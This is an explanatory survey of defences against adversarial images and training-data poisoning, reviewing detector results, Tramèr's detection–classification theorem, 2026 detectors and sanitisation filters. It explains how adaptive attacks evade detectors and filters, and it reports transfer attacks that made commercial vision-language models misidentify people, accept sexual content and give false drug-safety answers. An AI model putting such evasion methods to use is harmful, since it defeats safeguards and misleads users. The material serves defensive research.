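Feature squeezing, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2017, runs the network on an image and on a simplified copy, such as one that is smoothed or has fewer brightness levels. Simplifying the image may remove a small perturbation, but a clear picture of a 7 should still look like a 7. If the network gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for the original image and (0.3, 0.7) for the copy, the absolute differences add up to 1.2. The detector flags the image if this total exceeds a threshold set on clean images.

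A simpler method by Li and Li blurred each image by replacing every pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 square around it, then used the classifier's prediction for the blurred image. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, this restored the correct label for 80% of adversarial inputs from an ordinary low-confidence attack. Comparing the labels before and after blurring would therefore have flagged those inputs.

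But blurring only adds a layer to the front of the network. When Carlini and Wagner included that layer in their attack, the average distance to an adversarial input did not increase. Feature squeezing is slightly harder to beat because the attacker must fool the network on both copies, but Ma and colleagues list it among the defences that optimisation attacks can at least partly evade.

### What the detectors need, and what they can screen

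The methods differ in what the defender must have:

| Detector | Attack examples | Clean reference data | Access to the network | Scores single items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | No | A batch | None | No |
| Added class | Yes | Training set | Retraining | Yes |
| Network on an inner layer | Yes | Training set | Inner layer | Yes |
| Density | No | Labelled images | Last hidden layer | Yes |
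| Dropout uncertainty | No | For the threshold | Control of dropout | Yes |
| LID | Yes | A batch | Inner layers | Yes |
| Mahalanobis distance | To combine layers | Labelled images | Inner layers | Yes |
| Feature squeezing | No | For the threshold | Output scores | Yes |

All of them except the two-sample test can in principle screen individual items in a training pool, if the defender has a network that the suspect data did not influence. They might find perturbed images that a deployed system has stored with the wrong label. The two-sample test could at most show that a whole contribution, such as everything from one supplier, differs from trusted data. Grosse and colleagues expected the test to work on poisoned data too, but did not try it.

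Most of these detectors don't use a training example's label, so they would not detect that an ordinary 7 is labelled "1". Density and Mahalanobis distance could be adapted to measure how well an example fits its labelled class instead of the class the network predicts. A 7 labelled "1" should then be far from the other 1s. Some poison filters use feature space in a similar way.

### The 2017 test of ten detectors

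Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, including those by Grosse, Metzen, Feinman, Li and their colleagues, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. LID and the Mahalanobis detector came later. They considered three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

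In every test, the attacker aimed for a specific wrong label. The table gives the detection rate for zero-knowledge attacks and the average $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation before and after the attacker took the detector into account.

| Detector | Dataset | Caught when unaware | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network on the pixels | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
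| Network on an inner layer | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% of clean images flagged | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density | MNIST | Most (no rate given) | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | 95% | About 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 by 3 blur | MNIST | 80% | 2.05 | No increase |

Dropout lengthened the perturbations most overall, making them about five times as long on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, density required slightly longer perturbations than dropout (3.81 against 3.68), although Carlini and Wagner call dropout's distance the largest in their tests. They considered the CIFAR-10 perturbations still invisible, although a length of 1.1 is more than twice the usual limit of 0.5. On MNIST, people could begin to notice perturbations of these lengths.

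Density failed to detect adversarial images on CIFAR-10 even when the attacker was unaware of the detector. The adversarial image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density in 92% of cases, also with a Carlini–Wagner attack. But they used the $\ell_0$ version, whose perturbations had an average $\ell_2$ length of 2.70, many times longer than those of the $\ell_2$ attack.

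Three of the remaining detectors used principal component analysis, which describes images by directions, ordered from most to least variation among the training images. One looked for unusual values along the last directions, which had been found in adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner traced these values to the borders of MNIST images, which are almost always black. Attacks tend to make border pixels slightly grey, and an attacker can avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

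Another defense kept only the first 25 directions, which made a simple network nearly three times as hard to fool, but still easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network, the standard type for images. The third defense applied the analysis to inner layers. When Carlini and Wagner trained it to catch their attack, it also flagged over 90% of clean images as adversarial.

### How the attacks got past the detectors

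Most of the successful attacks searched for a small perturbation as usual, but also required the detector to accept the image. When the detector was itself a network, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as one more class to avoid. For a density-based detector, they first found an ordinary adversarial input, then adjusted it until its density was higher than that of half the training images.

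Carlini and Wagner needed two attempts to evade the detector that uses dropout to measure a network's uncertainty. Their first attack added the uncertainty directly to the objective, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They found that the uncertainty depends on probabilities, which vary too widely in scale for gradient descent to work well. They then searched for images that fooled many copies of the network at once, each with different units randomly dropped, and 98% of those evaded the detector.

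Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. To test the added-class defence, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data and the defender the other half. The attacker trained a copy of the defended network and made adversarial images against the copy. Those images fooled the real network 98% of the time, with perturbations only 4% longer than those needed without the defence. Against the density detector, an attacker with 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge.

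### Rules for testing a detector

Carlini and Wagner drew several rules from these results. Designers should test with strong iterative attacks, because most detectors that caught the fast gradient sign method or JSMA failed against better ones. They should also show that an attacker who knows the detector cannot evade it by running gradient descent on an objective suited to it. Testing on MNIST alone is not enough, as the border pixels show. Designers should also release their code, which had not happened for seven of the ten detectors.

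Designers should also report the rates of missed attacks and false alarms separately, because accuracy combines them. Ideally, they would include the share of attacks caught when the detector flags only 1% of clean images. Uelwer and colleagues, for example, reported 94% accuracy, but if 1% of inputs were adversarial and the detector erred equally often on clean and adversarial images, only about 13% of flagged images would be adversarial. They also tested several strong attacks, but none designed to evade the detector.

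Detectors remain useful against people who run a standard attack without considering the defence. The added class caught nearly all such inputs on MNIST, and dropout caught 95% on CIFAR-10. But even an attacker who ignores the detector may compute the inputs on another network, and this was enough to defeat LID. The added class did better on MNIST, where it caught all fast gradient sign inputs of the usual strength and 97% of JSMA inputs that Grosse and colleagues had computed on an ordinary network. Metzen and colleagues suggest using an alarm to call in a person, for example when a face-recognition system is checking someone's identity. A false alarm then leads to a manual check, and a missed attack leaves the system no worse off than it would be without the detector.

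## Is detecting adversarial inputs easier than classifying them correctly?

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is easier only to a limited extent. Given unlimited computing time, a robust detector can also serve as a robust classifier against perturbations half as large. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to flag a tampered image, while a robust classifier has to label it correctly, and researchers kept proposing detectors after the 2017 test of ten had gone badly.

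### From a detector to a classifier

In this proof, a detector is a classifier with one extra answer, "reject". The detector is robust on an image $x$ at distance $d$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every other input within $d$ of $x$, either gives that same label or rejects. A detector that rejects everything is not robust by this definition, because it also rejects $x$.

Tramèr builds a classifier from such a detector as follows:

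1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within $d/2$ of the input for a point that the detector accepts, and return the detector's label for that point.
3. If there is no such point, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by at most $d/2$, to $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct, since $\hat{x}$ is within $d$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, a complete search always finds something, because $x$ itself is within $d/2$ and the detector accepts it. The search may return a different accepted point, $x'$, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that point can be:

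$$\text{dist}(x, x') \le \text{dist}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{dist}(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{d}{2} + \frac{d}{2} = d.$$

The detector gives no wrong labels within $d$ of $x$, so its label for $x'$ is correct. The classifier is therefore robust at $d/2$ on every image where the detector is robust at $d$.

For example, suppose each input is a single number, with a clean "1" at 0 and a clean "7" at 10. The detector accepts inputs from −1 to 1 as "1" and inputs from 9 to 11 as "7", and rejects everything else. It is robust at a distance of 8, because an attacker would have to move either digit by 9 to get a wrong label. If the attacker moves the "1" from 0 to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8, where the only accepted points lie between 0 and 1, and returns "1".

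The example also shows why the distance halves. An input at 5 could be an altered "1" or an altered "7". A classifier has to give that input one label, so it can't be robust at a distance of 5 on both digits, but a detector can reject the input. Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender sends every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

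Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at $d/2$ becomes a detector that is robust at $d$ if it rejects every input that has a differently labelled point within $d/2$. If an image altered by at most $d$ passed this check with a wrong label, the point halfway back to the original would have the wrong label too. That point is within $d/2$ of the original, so the classifier would not be robust at $d/2$. On the number line, a classifier that splits the digits at 5 becomes a detector that rejects everything between 1 and 9. The detector also rejects clean images within $d/2$ of the decision boundary, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

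### What the theorem leaves open

Detection could still be much easier in practice. For a photograph, step 2 searches thousands of dimensions for a point that a neural network accepts. Trying every point is impossible and gradient descent can fail, so a fast detector does not necessarily yield a usable classifier.

Tramèr doubts that this loophole helps much. His construction uses the trained detector unchanged and needs more computing time for each input, but no extra training data. The evidence he cites suggests that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, for instance, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but accuracy drops on new images. If he is right, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 should surprise us as much as a classifier with 90% at 4/255. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether extra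 computing time could make classifiers much more robust.

The theorem does not cover adversarial patches, which change a small connected region by any amount. Two small patches in opposite corners add up to a change that no single small patch can make, so patch size does not obey the triangle inequality.

### An audit of fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. For each result, he subtracted the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's error on clean images from 100%. If the test used the strongest possible attacks, the remainder is a lower limit on the robust accuracy that the result implies. He then looked up the best robust classifier at half the distance.

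The results for 12 of the 14 implied a classifier more robust than any then known. The table shows five detectors from the previous two sections.

| Detector | Dataset | Distance | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | $\ell_2$, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
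| Random-noise test | CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

The Mahalanobis result implies a robust accuracy of 81% at 10/255, which would still be a record. The classifiers in the last column date from 2022 or earlier, but even the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the smaller distance of 8/255.

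One MNIST detector from 2021 had an implied robust accuracy of at least 74% at an $\ell_2$ distance of 8.9, even though its designers had used an adaptive attack. That distance is larger than the average gap between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed to change an image that much could often replace a 7 with a real 1, which no detector could rightly flag as adversarial.

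Most of the 14 designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates for the worst attack. The audit therefore shows that the measured detection rates are unlikely to hold against every attacker, not that they were wrong. Passing the audit is also only weak evidence that a detector is robust. By 2020, other researchers had bypassed one of the two that passed, the random-noise test of Roth and colleagues.

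Results for detectors with proven robustness closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr cites had a robust accuracy of 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%.

### A second network that checks the first

Several detectors from 2026 have been tested against attackers who know about them. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, to check its answers. During training, an attack perturbs images within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and tries to fool both networks. It also tries to make the classifier's inner activations resemble the "signature" of the wrong class, a set of up to 256 activations that best separate genuine members of the class from adversarial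 ones. The verifier learns to give these images their original labels. After training, the detector rejects an image if the verifier assigns an unusually low probability to the classifier's label.

They tested it on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, a set of small photographs with fewer labelled examples than CIFAR-10. Each attack was meant to fool the classifier and evade the detector. The table shows the share of successful adversarial inputs that the detector caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

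| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ attack (PGD), budget 8/255 | $\ell_2$ attack (Carlini–Wagner style), budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | 41.7% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% | 62.0% |

Two other $\ell_\infty$ attacks that were not used to train the verifier gave almost the same results as PGD. Four simpler detectors, including one based on the Mahalanobis distance, missed 97% to 100% of the $\ell_\infty$ attacks aimed at them.

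The improvement comes from training against attacks. In one comparison, removing this training raised the share of attacks that got past the CIFAR-10 detector from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures made detection slightly worse, since removing them lowered that share from 57.2% to 51.1%, but they raised the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 5.6% of clean images and missed 57.2% of attacks, and the classifier got 7.0% of clean images wrong. Subtracting Tramèr's sum of these error rates from 100% leaves a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255. This is plausible because the implied classifier's robust accuracy at 4/255 is far below the 79% in his audit. But the result is weak compared with existing robust classifiers, which count as detectors under his definition even if they never reject an input. The leading model on RobustBench reaches 73.71% at 8/255, though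 with a much larger network and far more training data.

The failure in $\ell_2$ was also predictable for CIFAR-10. A detector that was robust at 3.0 would imply a classifier that was robust at 1.5, and the best classifier in the audit had a robust accuracy of only 30% at 1.45. STL-10 images are three times as wide and high as CIFAR-10 images. If the networks used them at full size, the same $\ell_2$ budget allowed a smaller change per pixel, which may explain the better result on STL-10.

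### Moving a detector to a new classifier

A detector that uses a network's inner layers stops working when the network is replaced. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, try to reuse such a detector instead of training a new one. They summarise the features at each of four stages of the network as a vector of 128 numbers and compute how similar the vectors are to one another. A small graph network, which combines each vector with the ones most similar to it, then estimates the probability that the image is adversarial.

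For a new classifier, the graph network stays fixed. Training changes only the layers that produce the four vectors and a set of small corrections, which use the old classifier's vectors for the same image as a guide. Both classifiers must therefore run on every input.

The tests covered CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, three pairs of networks, and four $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255 that targeted both the classifier and the detector. The adapted detector had an average AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. Reusing the old detector without adaptation gave 0.299, which is worse than guessing. With only 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better than the adapted one (0.789 against 0.764).

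At a fixed threshold, the transferred detector's accuracy was only 70.8%. Assuming half the test images were adversarial, its false positive and miss rates added up to about 58%. The classifiers also misclassified 15% of clean images. Adding this to the 58%, as in Tramèr's sum, leaves a robust accuracy of about 27%.

Even this result may be too favourable to the detector, because the attacks got worse at evading it as they ran longer. The detector's AUROC was 0.836 against a single gradient step and 0.912 against a 100-step attack. Each attack maximised the classifier's loss minus the detector's loss, with equal weights. The detector's loss cannot fall below zero, but the classifier's can keep growing. A long attack may therefore keep increasing the classifier's loss after the image is misclassified, instead of evading the detector. An attack that stopped increasing the classifier's loss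 once the label was wrong would probably evade the detector better.

### Comparing an image with seventy phrases

Vision-language models such as CLIP can measure how well an image matches a piece of text. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare each image with 70 general phrases in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. They reduce the 70 similarity scores to a profile of 43 numbers. The profile includes how strongly the image matches each category, whether related phrases get similar scores, and how much the scores change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network then classifies the profile as clean or adversarial.

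On CIFAR-10, STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, the detector had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.9995 when trained and tested on the same fixed attack. Its AUROC stayed above 0.90 when it was trained on PGD and tested on other attacks. In one CIFAR-10 test, it caught 92.9% of PGD inputs at a false positive rate of 5%.

The average AUROC fell to 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10 against attacks that took the detector into account. Four detectors based on distances or densities in CLIP's feature space did worse, averaging between 0.648 and 0.752. Vashagh and Razavi-Far say little about how these attacks targeted the detectors, so it is hard to judge whether a stronger attack would lower the figures further.

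### Judging a batch

*USAD* returns to the two-sample test, which is applied to whole batches of images. The older test uses the MMD and mainly detects a shift in the average features. *USAD* instead measures how widely the features of a batch are spread and how the features of each image vary when random noise is added many times. As in the older test, the threshold limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches.

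The test flagged every batch of ten adversarial images made with PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, while a recent MMD test flagged 29%. The designers then changed PGD so that it also minimised the test's statistic. The detection rate fell to 81.8% for batches of ten but was 99.8% for batches of 20 and 100% for batches of 30. Combining the measurements was important, because an attack on the spread alone cut that measurement's detection rate from 100% to 18.6%.

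An attacker can also hide adversarial images among those from ordinary users. With plain PGD attacks, the test flagged 90% of 50-image batches when 20 images were adversarial, but only 35% when 10 were. Harmless changes in the incoming images can also trigger the test.

Tramèr's theorem doesn't directly apply here because it requires a detector that accepts or rejects each input separately. Treating the whole batch as a single input would require the detector to reject every batch in which even one altered image got a wrong label, which *USAD* cannot do. *USAD*'s high detection rates therefore don't imply a record-breaking classifier. The defender also can't use them to determine which images to remove.

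### Watching a sequence of queries

An attacker without access to the network's gradients has to send the network images to learn about its decision boundary. If the network returns only labels, this can take tens of thousands of very similar queries. Stateful detection stores past queries and looks for a series of similar ones. The original version compared queries only from the same account, so an attacker could evade it by using several accounts. A later system, Blacklight, reduces each image to a set of short codes called hashes and compares them with those of all earlier queries, whoever sent them.

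Similarity alone is an unreliable sign of an attack, because a surveillance camera also sends thousands of nearly identical images, and an attacker can add random changes to make queries look less alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) points out that these systems use fast approximations based on hashes, since comparing images thoroughly takes too long. An attacker can therefore design similar queries that have different hashes, and such queries evaded Blacklight.

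Their own system first uses a randomised hash, whose random part stays secret, to group similar queries. It then checks whether the network's output probabilities within a group depend on one another over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier outputs, so the outputs should be correlated, while those for ordinary camera images should not be. This may not hold for every camera, since a slow change in the light could also produce correlated outputs.

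Lee and colleagues report that their detection system has a true positive rate of up to 100% against four query-based attacks and a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for existing systems. They also report that it withstands OARS, an attack that adapts its queries to avoid stateful detection.

Such systems can't help if the attacker sends only one image, because there is no series of queries to detect. The attacker can compute the perturbation on a public network and submit the finished image to a different one.

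### Attacks on commercial systems in 2026

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used this approach against six commercial vision-language models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. They ran ordinary PGD on several public CLIP models at once, a technique from 2016, and gave the resulting images to the commercial models, whose weights they did not know.

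In hundreds of attempts to make a model misidentify a person or accept sexual content it should have blocked, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. Any checks these systems ran on incoming images did not reliably stop a basic attack. Other images made a model label a real news photograph as fake, or describe a drug that causes birth defects as safe in pregnancy. Training a model to be honest or to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this, because the model's answer honestly reflects its mistaken perception of the image.

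Zhang and colleagues describe the robustness of computer vision as "still largely unsolved". They consider their attack success rates lower bounds, since an attacker could try several images before using one. They advise against presenting vision models' answers as authoritative until the problem is solved.

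## How can poisoned samples be filtered out before training?

The simplest filters remove outliers, which are training samples that look unusual compared with others that have the same label. Researchers developed these filters mainly against availability attacks, which try to raise a classifier's overall error. The filters worked well against attackers who had not planned for them but poorly against some who had.

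### A choice that depends on a model not yet trained

The attacker has to choose the poison before the defender trains the model. Let $D$ be the genuine training data, $P$ the poisoned samples, $V$ a separate set of genuine samples on which the attacker measures the damage, and $L$ the average loss. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{P}\; L(w^*; V) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* = \arg\min_{w} L(w;\, D \cup P).$$

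This is a two-level problem. On the lower level, the defender fits the weights $w$ to all the data, including the poison. On the upper level, the attacker looks for the poison that makes the fitted weights perform worst on $V$. Changing one poisoned sample changes the fitted weights, so the attacker must refit them for every candidate. Paudice and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general and that practical attacks may stop at a local maximum. The damage measured in an experiment is therefore only a lower bound on the damage the worst poison could do.

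In a very simple learner, the most extreme poisoned samples do the most damage. Suppose a spam filter counts suspicious words and sets its threshold halfway between the averages for good mail and spam. Ten good emails average 2 such words and ten spam emails average 12, so the threshold is 7. An attacker can add one email labelled "good". An ordinary spam email with 12 suspicious words raises the average for good mail to 2.9 and the threshold to about 7.5. An email with 112 suspicious words raises both the average for good mail and the threshold to 12, so about half of all spam gets through.

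Linear classifiers behave similarly, because the loss on a poisoned sample can grow without limit as the sample moves away from the genuine data. In a two-feature illustration by Paudice and colleagues, one poisoned sample among 50 genuine ones significantly changed the decision boundary. The poisoned sample ended up on the edge of the region where the attacker was allowed to place it, far from the genuine samples with the same label.

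### An outlier filter for each class

The filter of Paudice and colleagues relies on this distance. The defender splits a small trusted dataset by class and fits one outlier detector to each part. The detector gives every sample a score, such as its distance to the fifth-nearest trusted sample of its labelled class. The filter discards any sample that scores above a threshold, which is set at a percentile of the trusted samples' own scores. At the 99th percentile, it should keep about 99% of genuine samples.

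The experiments tested five detectors on linear classifiers for two tasks, spam filtering (Spambase) and telling 1s from 7s in MNIST. For spam, they used 200 emails to train the classifier, 200 to fit the detectors and up to 40 added poisoned samples (20% of the training set). For digits, they used 800 images for training and 800 for the detectors. The table shows the average test error over ten random splits, with detector thresholds at the 99th percentile.

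| Filter | Spam, no poison | Spam, 20% poison | Digits, no poison | Digits, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 19.5% | 3.7% | 39.1% |
| Distance to 5th-nearest sample | 11.4% | 11.4% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Distance to 5th-nearest of 20 random samples | 11.3% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| Distance to nearest of 20 random samples | 11.3% | 11.6% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| One-class support vector machine | 11.4% | 13.7% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
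| Local density | 11.1% | 11.1% | 4.1% | 7.9% |

All five detectors removed most of the damage and did little harm when there was no poison. Local density was the best detector for spam and the worst for digits, probably because density is hard to estimate with 784 features. A stricter threshold, at the 90th percentile, raised its error on poisoned digits to 15.5%.

However, the experiment used as much trusted data as training data. A classifier trained only on the 800 trusted digits would presumably have had an error of about 3.7%, well below the 7.0% that the best filters achieved. Filtering makes sense only when the untrusted data can improve the classifier, for example because there is much more of it than trusted data.

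### Why flipped labels are harder to catch

The filter cut the spam classifier's error from 19.5% to 11.6% for computed poisons, and from 18.0% to 14.9% when 20% of the labels were flipped at random. It thus undid about 95% of the increase in error caused by the computed poisons, but less than half of the increase caused by the random flips.

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that label flipping leaves the sample unchanged. The filter can therefore catch a flipped sample only if it lies far from its labelled class. To be caught, a spam email labelled "good" must be further from trusted good emails than 99% of good emails are. Many spam emails are too close to be caught because the two classes overlap. Random flips were also harder to detect than flips chosen for the damage they would do, since the most damaging ones tend to lie far from their labelled class. On the digits,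 where 1s and 7s are well separated, the filter did reduce the damage from the chosen flips.

### Measuring what each sample does

Outlier filters can also flag harmless samples because they ignore a sample's effect on predictions, according to *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022). Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), a 2008 defence for spam filters, tests that effect directly. It trains the classifier with and without a suspect sample and rejects the sample if including it lowers accuracy on other data too much. According to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), RONI bases the limit for this drop on the average negative impact of the training samples.

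The method is slow. If training takes one minute, testing each of 60,000 samples once takes about 42 days. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) notes that the method can also overfit when there are few samples compared with the number of features. It can also miss poisoned samples that do their harm in combination. If the method only removes samples that raise the error by more than 0.1 percentage points, a hundred poisoned samples that each raise it by 0.05 points will all pass, although together they might raise it by five points.

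Influence functions avoid the retraining. For a trained model with $n$ training samples, they estimate how the loss on $V$ would change if the defender removed the sample $z$:

$$\text{change in loss} \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(V)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z).$$

Here $\nabla \ell(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ with respect to the model's weights, $\nabla L(V)$ is the gradient of the average loss on $V$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A large negative value means that removing the sample should help. Koh and Liang proposed the method in 2017, and Paudice and colleagues describe it as a way to find the samples that a person should examine.

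The estimate is less accurate for extreme samples. In the spam example, removing the email with 112 suspicious words lowers the average for good mail by exactly 10, but the influence estimate is 9.1. Using $H^{-1}$ also takes a lot of computation for models with many weights. And because the method scores samples one at a time, it has much the same difficulty with groups as RONI.

### Correcting labels instead of removing samples

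If a sample is genuine and only its label is wrong, the defender can try to restore the label. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) does this by checking each training sample against its $k$ nearest neighbours. The sample gets the neighbours' most common label if at least a fraction $\eta$ of them have it. For example, a 7 labelled "1" would be relabelled "7" if eight of its ten nearest neighbours were labelled "7" and $\eta$ was 0.8 or less.

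They tested this on breast-cancer data, Spambase and the 1s and 7s of MNIST, with 100 training samples each. Their attack greedily flipped whichever label most increased the loss. With 20% of labels flipped, a linear classifier's error rose by a factor of 2.8 on the breast-cancer data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on Spambase. Relabelling brought the error back to about its level without poisoning on the breast-cancer data and Spambase, and slightly above that level on the digits.

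The experiments used $\eta = 0.5$. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half the votes, so at this setting every sample gets the most common label among its neighbours, and its original label affects only the labels of other samples. This inevitably corrupts some correct labels where the classes overlap, and when there was no attack, the classifier did slightly worse than one trained on unfiltered data. A higher $\eta$ changes fewer labels but repairs less damage.

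The defender also needs a trusted validation set to choose $k$. Paudice and colleagues used one with 100 samples, as many as the training set. The method also assumes that most neighbours have correct labels. If an attacker relabels a whole cluster of similar 7s as "1", their neighbours will have the same wrong label, so the method will keep it and may even relabel an untouched 7 among them as "1". Paudice and colleagues left such coordinated attacks to future work.

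### Poisons designed to pass the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested what happens when the attacker plans for a filter. They used five, which score a sample by:

- its distance from the centre of its class;
- its distance from that centre along the line joining the two class centres;
- its loss under a model trained on all the data, poison included;
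- how far it lies outside the few directions in which the data mostly vary;
- its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour.

Koh and colleagues tested five filters on training data for linear support vector machines. Each filter removed the 5% of samples in each class with the highest scores. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and counted the lowest resulting error, so an attack had to get past all five to do well. The attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the defender's training method, and could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data.

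| Dataset | Training samples | Features | Clean error | Error after poisoning and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish (dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | About 8% |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Hardly changed |

None of the older attacks tested got past the filters. The new ones did so partly by placing poisons close together. Six identical samples each have five neighbours at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter treats them as ordinary, however far they lie from the other data. Clustering also makes the model more likely to fit the poisons, which lowers their loss and helps them past the loss filter. The direction toward the cluster can also become one of the main directions in which the data vary.

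Clustering the poisoned samples does not get them past the two filters based on class centres, because 3% of the data can barely move a centre. To evade these filters, the attacker keeps the poisoned samples within the permitted distance. The attacker has many ways to do this in the text datasets, which have thousands of features, many irrelevant to the classification.

Poisoning 3% of the training data can raise the error by 20 percentage points. A few samples can have this disproportionate effect because practical learners minimise a substitute loss that has no upper limit. Koh and colleagues note that if a learner could directly minimise the number of training errors, the same share of poison could add only about three points, at least on the training set.

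Another option is to use training methods that limit the influence of malicious samples, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, describes. These need no clean validation data, but the defender has to alter the learning algorithm. One simple change to try is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In the Enron tests, it generally made the results worse when the defender filtered by distance from the class centre, apparently because the model became less able to fit the clean and poisoned samples together.

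The attacker's detailed knowledge mattered most for the loss filter. When the defender used a different loss function or made only one pass through the training data, that filter prevented much of the damage, but the attacks still worked against the other four filters. A person might also have noticed some of the poisoned samples, because word counts that pass a filter may not match any grammatical email.

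All these results are for linear models, and Koh and colleagues could not say whether their attacks would work on neural networks. *Witches' Brew* (2020) provides some evidence from a different kind of poison, aimed at particular images. It tested an outlier filter on CIFAR-10. Of the 500 samples the filter removed, an average of 248 were poisoned, compared with 200 for random removal.

### A limit on the damage

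In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) derived an approximate upper bound on the damage from any poisoned samples that pass a given filter. They did so because testing a filter against more attacks cannot show that it is safe from untested ones.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the number of poisoned samples per clean one, $F$ the set of all samples that the filter would accept, $\hat\theta$ the model that the defender ends up with, and $\theta$ any other model of the same type. Write $C$ for the average loss on clean data and $Q$ for the average loss on the poison. Then

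$$C(\hat\theta) \;\le\; C(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon Q(\hat\theta) \;\le\; C(\theta) + \varepsilon Q(\theta) \;\le\; C(\theta) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

The first inequality holds because losses are never negative. The second holds because the trained model has the lowest total loss, and the third because no accepted sample can have a loss above the maximum over $F$. The final expression doesn't depend on the attacker, so the defender can look for the $\theta$ that minimizes it.

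Suppose a model has an average clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 0.1 on anything the filter accepts. With 30 poisons per 100 clean samples, the bound is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.08. A support vector machine's loss is at least 1 on every misclassified sample, so the error on the clean data is at most 8%.

The bound holds only under three conditions. The test loss must be close to the training loss, which requires enough data and a suitably regularised model. The filter must not change the model much by removing clean samples. The loss must also be convex, because an attacker might otherwise steer training into a bad local minimum, and this rules out neural networks. Computing the bound requires the clean data, so it can be used to test filters in advance but gives no guarantee for a deployed system.

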